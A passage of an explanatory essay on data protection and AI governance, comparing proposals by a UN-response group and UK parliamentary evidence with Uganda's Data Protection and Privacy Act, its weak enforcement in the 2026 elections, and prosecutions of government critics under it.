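For data governance, the UN had proposed data commons, or shared pools of data. The group suggested considering seven other models, taken from work by van Geuns and Brandusescu. They include cooperatives, trusts, fiduciaries that stand between individuals and the data collector, and Indigenous data sovereignty, which moves control from governments and institutions to Indigenous peoples. The remaining models are marketplaces where people sell their own data, intermediation that limits how much data a collector takes and for what purposes, and voluntary sharing for non-commercial purposes. The group wanted individuals and communities to choose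 among the models, but did not work out how any would operate in a particular country.

They warned against copying standards from the global North into countries with different needs. They also wanted large technology companies to work with local communities and train models on local data. That could help fill the gaps in African data, but it would mean collecting more of it. If the communities had no say over how it was used, this could lead to the kind of extraction that Iyer and colleagues criticised.

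### The evidence to the UK Parliament

In September 2025 Kiden, Yazdanpanah and six other co-authors submitted evidence to the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* dealt with British policy and did not discuss African countries. Much of it concerned the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, which proposes public datasets for AI research.

The group objected that the plan didn't define how the government would respect consent, especially for data it had already collected. If a hospital recorded a patient's scans in 2015 to treat her, she could not have agreed then to a use that nobody had thought of. The hospital could ask her now if it can find her, but asking a million former patients is expensive, and leaving out everyone who doesn't reply could distort the dataset. The group did not choose a solution.

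They also criticised the plan for proposing no external oversight body and no way for people to challenge decisions made with AI. They wanted liability rules to cover a system's whole life, from design to maintenance, because harm may come from the developer's update or the user's settings. They wanted discussion of regulation to start at the design stage, with a wide range of people imagining good and bad outcomes. They suggested adapting several approaches, including co-design, the method Kiden used in Dundee.

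Kiden gave oral evidence to the same committee on 29 October 2025. The best source for what she said herself is a summary by CCAIS (2026), her research project at Southampton. She told the committee that developers need to address bias in data before they deploy a system, and stressed co-design with the public. Her example was AI Otherwise, a project she leads that explores how people see AI by asking them to complete stories. She recommended stronger links between technologists and policymakers and more money for public engagement and AI literacy. The summary includes nothing from her on consent, data protection law or Africa.

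### What Uganda's Act requires

Under Uganda's *Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2019*, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person gives it through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Before collecting any data, a collector must obtain consent. It must also tell the person what data it wants and why, who will receive the data, how long it will keep them and what happens if they refuse. Later uses must be compatible with the original purpose.

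The woman in Kampala would have good grounds to complain about the weather app's use of her address book, even if her tap on "agree" counts as an affirmative action, because a company may process only the data it needs for its stated purpose.

The exceptions to the consent requirement are broad. Data can be collected without a person's consent where a law authorises it, where a public body needs the data for its public duty, or for national security, the investigation of crime, contracts, medical purposes or legal obligations. Some of these exceptions are unavoidable, since a tax office could collect little tax if it needed every taxpayer's consent. But they mean that the consent requirement barely restrains the state's largest databases. Restraint has to come from the other duties that public bodies share, which are to collect no more data than necessary, keep it secure, delete it on time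 and register with the regulator.

Ugandan law has a similar gap for automated decisions. A person can demand that nobody make a significant decision about her by software alone, which is close to the right of challenge that Kiden and her co-authors found missing from the British plan. But the Ugandan right doesn't apply when a company is deciding whether to enter into a contract with her. A woman turned down by loan software would probably fall under that exception.

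The Act applies to organisations abroad, and it also has a rule on data transfers for organisations "based in Uganda". A Kampala bank that stores its records in Ireland must ensure that Irish data protection is at least equivalent to Uganda's, or get its customers' consent. On the Act's wording alone, the transfer rule does not apply to a foreign app company that collects data directly onto its own servers, though the rest of the Act does.

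### The regulator and its powers

The Personal Data Protection Office, which is part of the National Information Technology Authority, oversees the law. The Act forbids anyone to direct or control the office, but its independence is limited because the authority, not the office, has the power to order an organisation to remedy a breach. Anyone who disagrees with the authority's decision can appeal to the minister for information technology, so a ministry that lost a case could appeal to a member of the same government.

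The Act itself doesn't let the regulator impose fines. Victims can sue for compensation, and courts can punish three offences: unlawfully obtaining or disclosing personal data, unlawfully destroying or altering it, and selling it. The penalty for unlawfully obtaining or disclosing data is a fine of up to 240 "currency points", up to ten years in prison, or both. A point is worth 20,000 shillings, so the maximum fine is 4.8 million shillings, somewhat over 1,000 US dollars.

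On top of the ordinary penalty, a court may fine a convicted company up to two percent of its annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of ten billion shillings, that would be up to 200 million shillings. The prosecution must first prove one of the three offences, which do not include failing to register or keeping records too long.

The ban on selling data also affects one of the models in the UN response, a marketplace where people sell their own data. This looks illegal under a rule against selling the personal data of "any person". But the section on direct marketing lets people agree to the use of their data for money. A Ugandan cooperative that wanted to charge companies for access would need legal advice first.

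### The regulator and the 2026 elections

Unwanted Witness, a digital rights organisation in Kampala, monitored the handling of personal data throughout the 2026 elections. Its *Uneven Enforcement of Data Protection Laws Puts Data Subjects’ Rights at Risk* (2026) described a working law that the main institutions had largely not followed. The regulator began work only in August 2021, more than two years after the Act came into force, so the 2026 general election was its first.

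The Electoral Commission bought 109,142 machines to check voters' fingerprints or faces. Under rules from 2025, officials at all 50,739 polling stations had to verify each voter by machine before handing over a ballot paper. The commission also used the national identity database to update the voters' register.

Yet the commission did not register with the regulator until 21 January 2026, six days after the vote, although Unwanted Witness had advised it to do so in March 2025. No political party registered. Unwanted Witness also found no published data protection impact assessment, a study of risks that organisations must carry out before high-risk processing. Regulations from 2021 require the regulator to publish a list of high-risk types of processing, but it had not done so.

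These findings differ in strength. The regulator's own register confirms that the commission registered late, but a risk assessment could exist without having been published. Registration is also only a first step, because a registered body can still handle data badly. Unwanted Witness is a campaigning organisation that had trained some of the people it was judging, but anyone can check the dates.

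It also criticised the opposition. The National Unity Platform asked supporters to phone at least 50 people each. If 10,000 did, they would make half a million calls, some to numbers taken from WhatsApp groups or business directories. A trader who gave her number to customers hadn't agreed to political calls. Still, phoning acquaintances about an election is ordinary campaigning. Unwanted Witness acknowledged that digital campaigning had partly made up for the opposition's poorer access to broadcasting, so strict rules for every volunteer could hurt the weaker party most.

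The regulator also had little visible role in the dispute over FANON, an app that let people search for voters by name. Its founders said they had compiled the data from registers on public display at polling stations. The commission asked the police to investigate possible unauthorised access to its systems. Even if the founders were right, the app raises a privacy problem. Anyone may look for a neighbour on a list at a polling station, but a searchable copy of millions of entries would be useful for political profiling.

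Kenya passed its data protection law in the same year as Uganda. According to Unwanted Witness, Kenya's regulator has issued election guidance that treats biometric checks as high-risk. The electoral commission, which holds more than 22 million voter records, announced in February 2025 that it had listed the data it held and assessed the risks, well before the 2027 election. Kenya's Supreme Court had annulled the 2017 presidential election, and the courts had demanded system logs and server details. Much of the evidence comes from Kenyan institutions' accounts of their own work, and abuses of political messaging continue there. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame Uganda's failures on how new its law is.

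### The charge against Sarah Bireete

On 30 December 2025 security forces arrested Sarah Bireete, a lawyer and government critic who heads the Centre for Constitutional Governance. Prosecutors charged her on 2 January under section 35 of the Act, which covers unlawfully obtaining or disclosing data. They alleged that she and others had obtained or disclosed voters' information during 2025 without the Electoral Commission's consent, according to the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders' *Uganda* (2026). She denied the allegation.

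The charge refers to the commission's consent, although elsewhere in the Act consent is given by the person the data describe. Protecting a data holder's control over its records can also protect individuals, for example when a clerk leaks patients' records without the hospital's consent. But the public needs to inspect a voters' register to catch mistakes and fraud. Amnesty International (2026) pointed out that the register is a public document, and the Act allows people to collect personal data from public records.

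The case remains unclear because the authorities gave no further details of what the activist had disclosed, according to Human Rights Watch's *Arrest of Ugandan Activist Ahead of Elections Spells Trouble* (2026). Publishing a few entries to expose an error would be very different from releasing a full copy with identity numbers. Her lawyers told the organisation that police had questioned her about social media posts critical of the government and President Museveni, which makes it more likely that her politics contributed to the arrest.

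Amnesty International USA's *Drop Charges Against Human Rights Lawyer* (2026) reported that the court refused Dr. Sarah Bireete bail on 21 January. The Electoral Commission registered the same day. Bireete left prison on 28 January after paying one million shillings and surrendering her passport, according to Nexus Media's *Court Grants Bail to Dr. Sarah Bireete* (2026).

The case was still open in the middle of the year. Front Line Defenders (2026) reported that people in a military vehicle abducted her on 28 June, held her for about three hours and released her without explanation. A court still held her passport, and a hearing was reportedly due on 9 July.

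In October prosecutors brought a similar charge against a TikTok user who posts as Mr Accountability, accusing him of obtaining and disclosing a man's photograph without the man's consent (Kabahumuza, 2026, *TikToker charged over alleged fake news, data disclosure*). The TikTok user had identified the man as an employee of State House, the president's office, and allegedly claimed that the man had used a gun to evict people from land. He denied the charges, and the court sent him to prison to await trial (allAfrica, 2026, *Uganda*). If the claim was false, the man in the photograph has a real grievance. Two cases are too few to show how prosecutors generally use the Act, but both defendants had publicly criticised people in power or the state.

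### How the proposals would work in Uganda

The comparison that follows is not Kiden's, and neither of her groups was writing about Uganda's elections.

Uganda already has the rule that the UN response recommends for foreign companies, but it is hard to enforce against a company with no office or assets in the country. The proposal assumes a regulator that can put pressure on such a company, perhaps with help from regulators elsewhere. The group's call for binding rules has a similar problem. The duty to register was already binding on the Electoral Commission and the parties, but Uganda lacked a regulator able and willing to enforce it against them before the vote.

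The concern in the parliamentary evidence about reusing old data applies well to the party's phone calls, where the law already normally requires consent. It is less helpful for the identity database, because the commission can rely on its public duty, and a citizen who refused to let it use her record might drop off the voters' register. Publishing the terms on which the two agencies share data, with a date for deletion, would protect her better than a consent form.

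An external oversight body would address a weakness in Uganda, as long as its decisions couldn't be appealed to a minister. Clearer rules on liability would also help with the telephone campaign, because it is uncertain whether the party or each volunteer is responsible if a number is misused.

Involving the public early requires the least from the regulator. In 2016 the voting machines were particularly poor at reading the fingerprints of older people and manual workers. The commission could have invited such voters to test the new machines before making them compulsory, and asked them what should happen when a machine failed. Kiden recommended something similar in her own oral evidence. But this approach depends on people feeling safe to criticise, and Unwanted Witness reported that fear of reprisals had made some people unwilling to speak candidly to its researchers.

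Neither submission deals with states that use data protection law against their critics. The UN response calls for AI governance to be based on human rights law, which protects free expression. However, a stronger regulator under the same minister could make such prosecutions easier. Unwanted Witness recommended that Parliament clarify the Act's safeguards for disclosures in the public interest. An explicit public interest defence would let Bireete argue that her disclosures benefited voters, but she could still spend weeks in prison before a court heard the argument.
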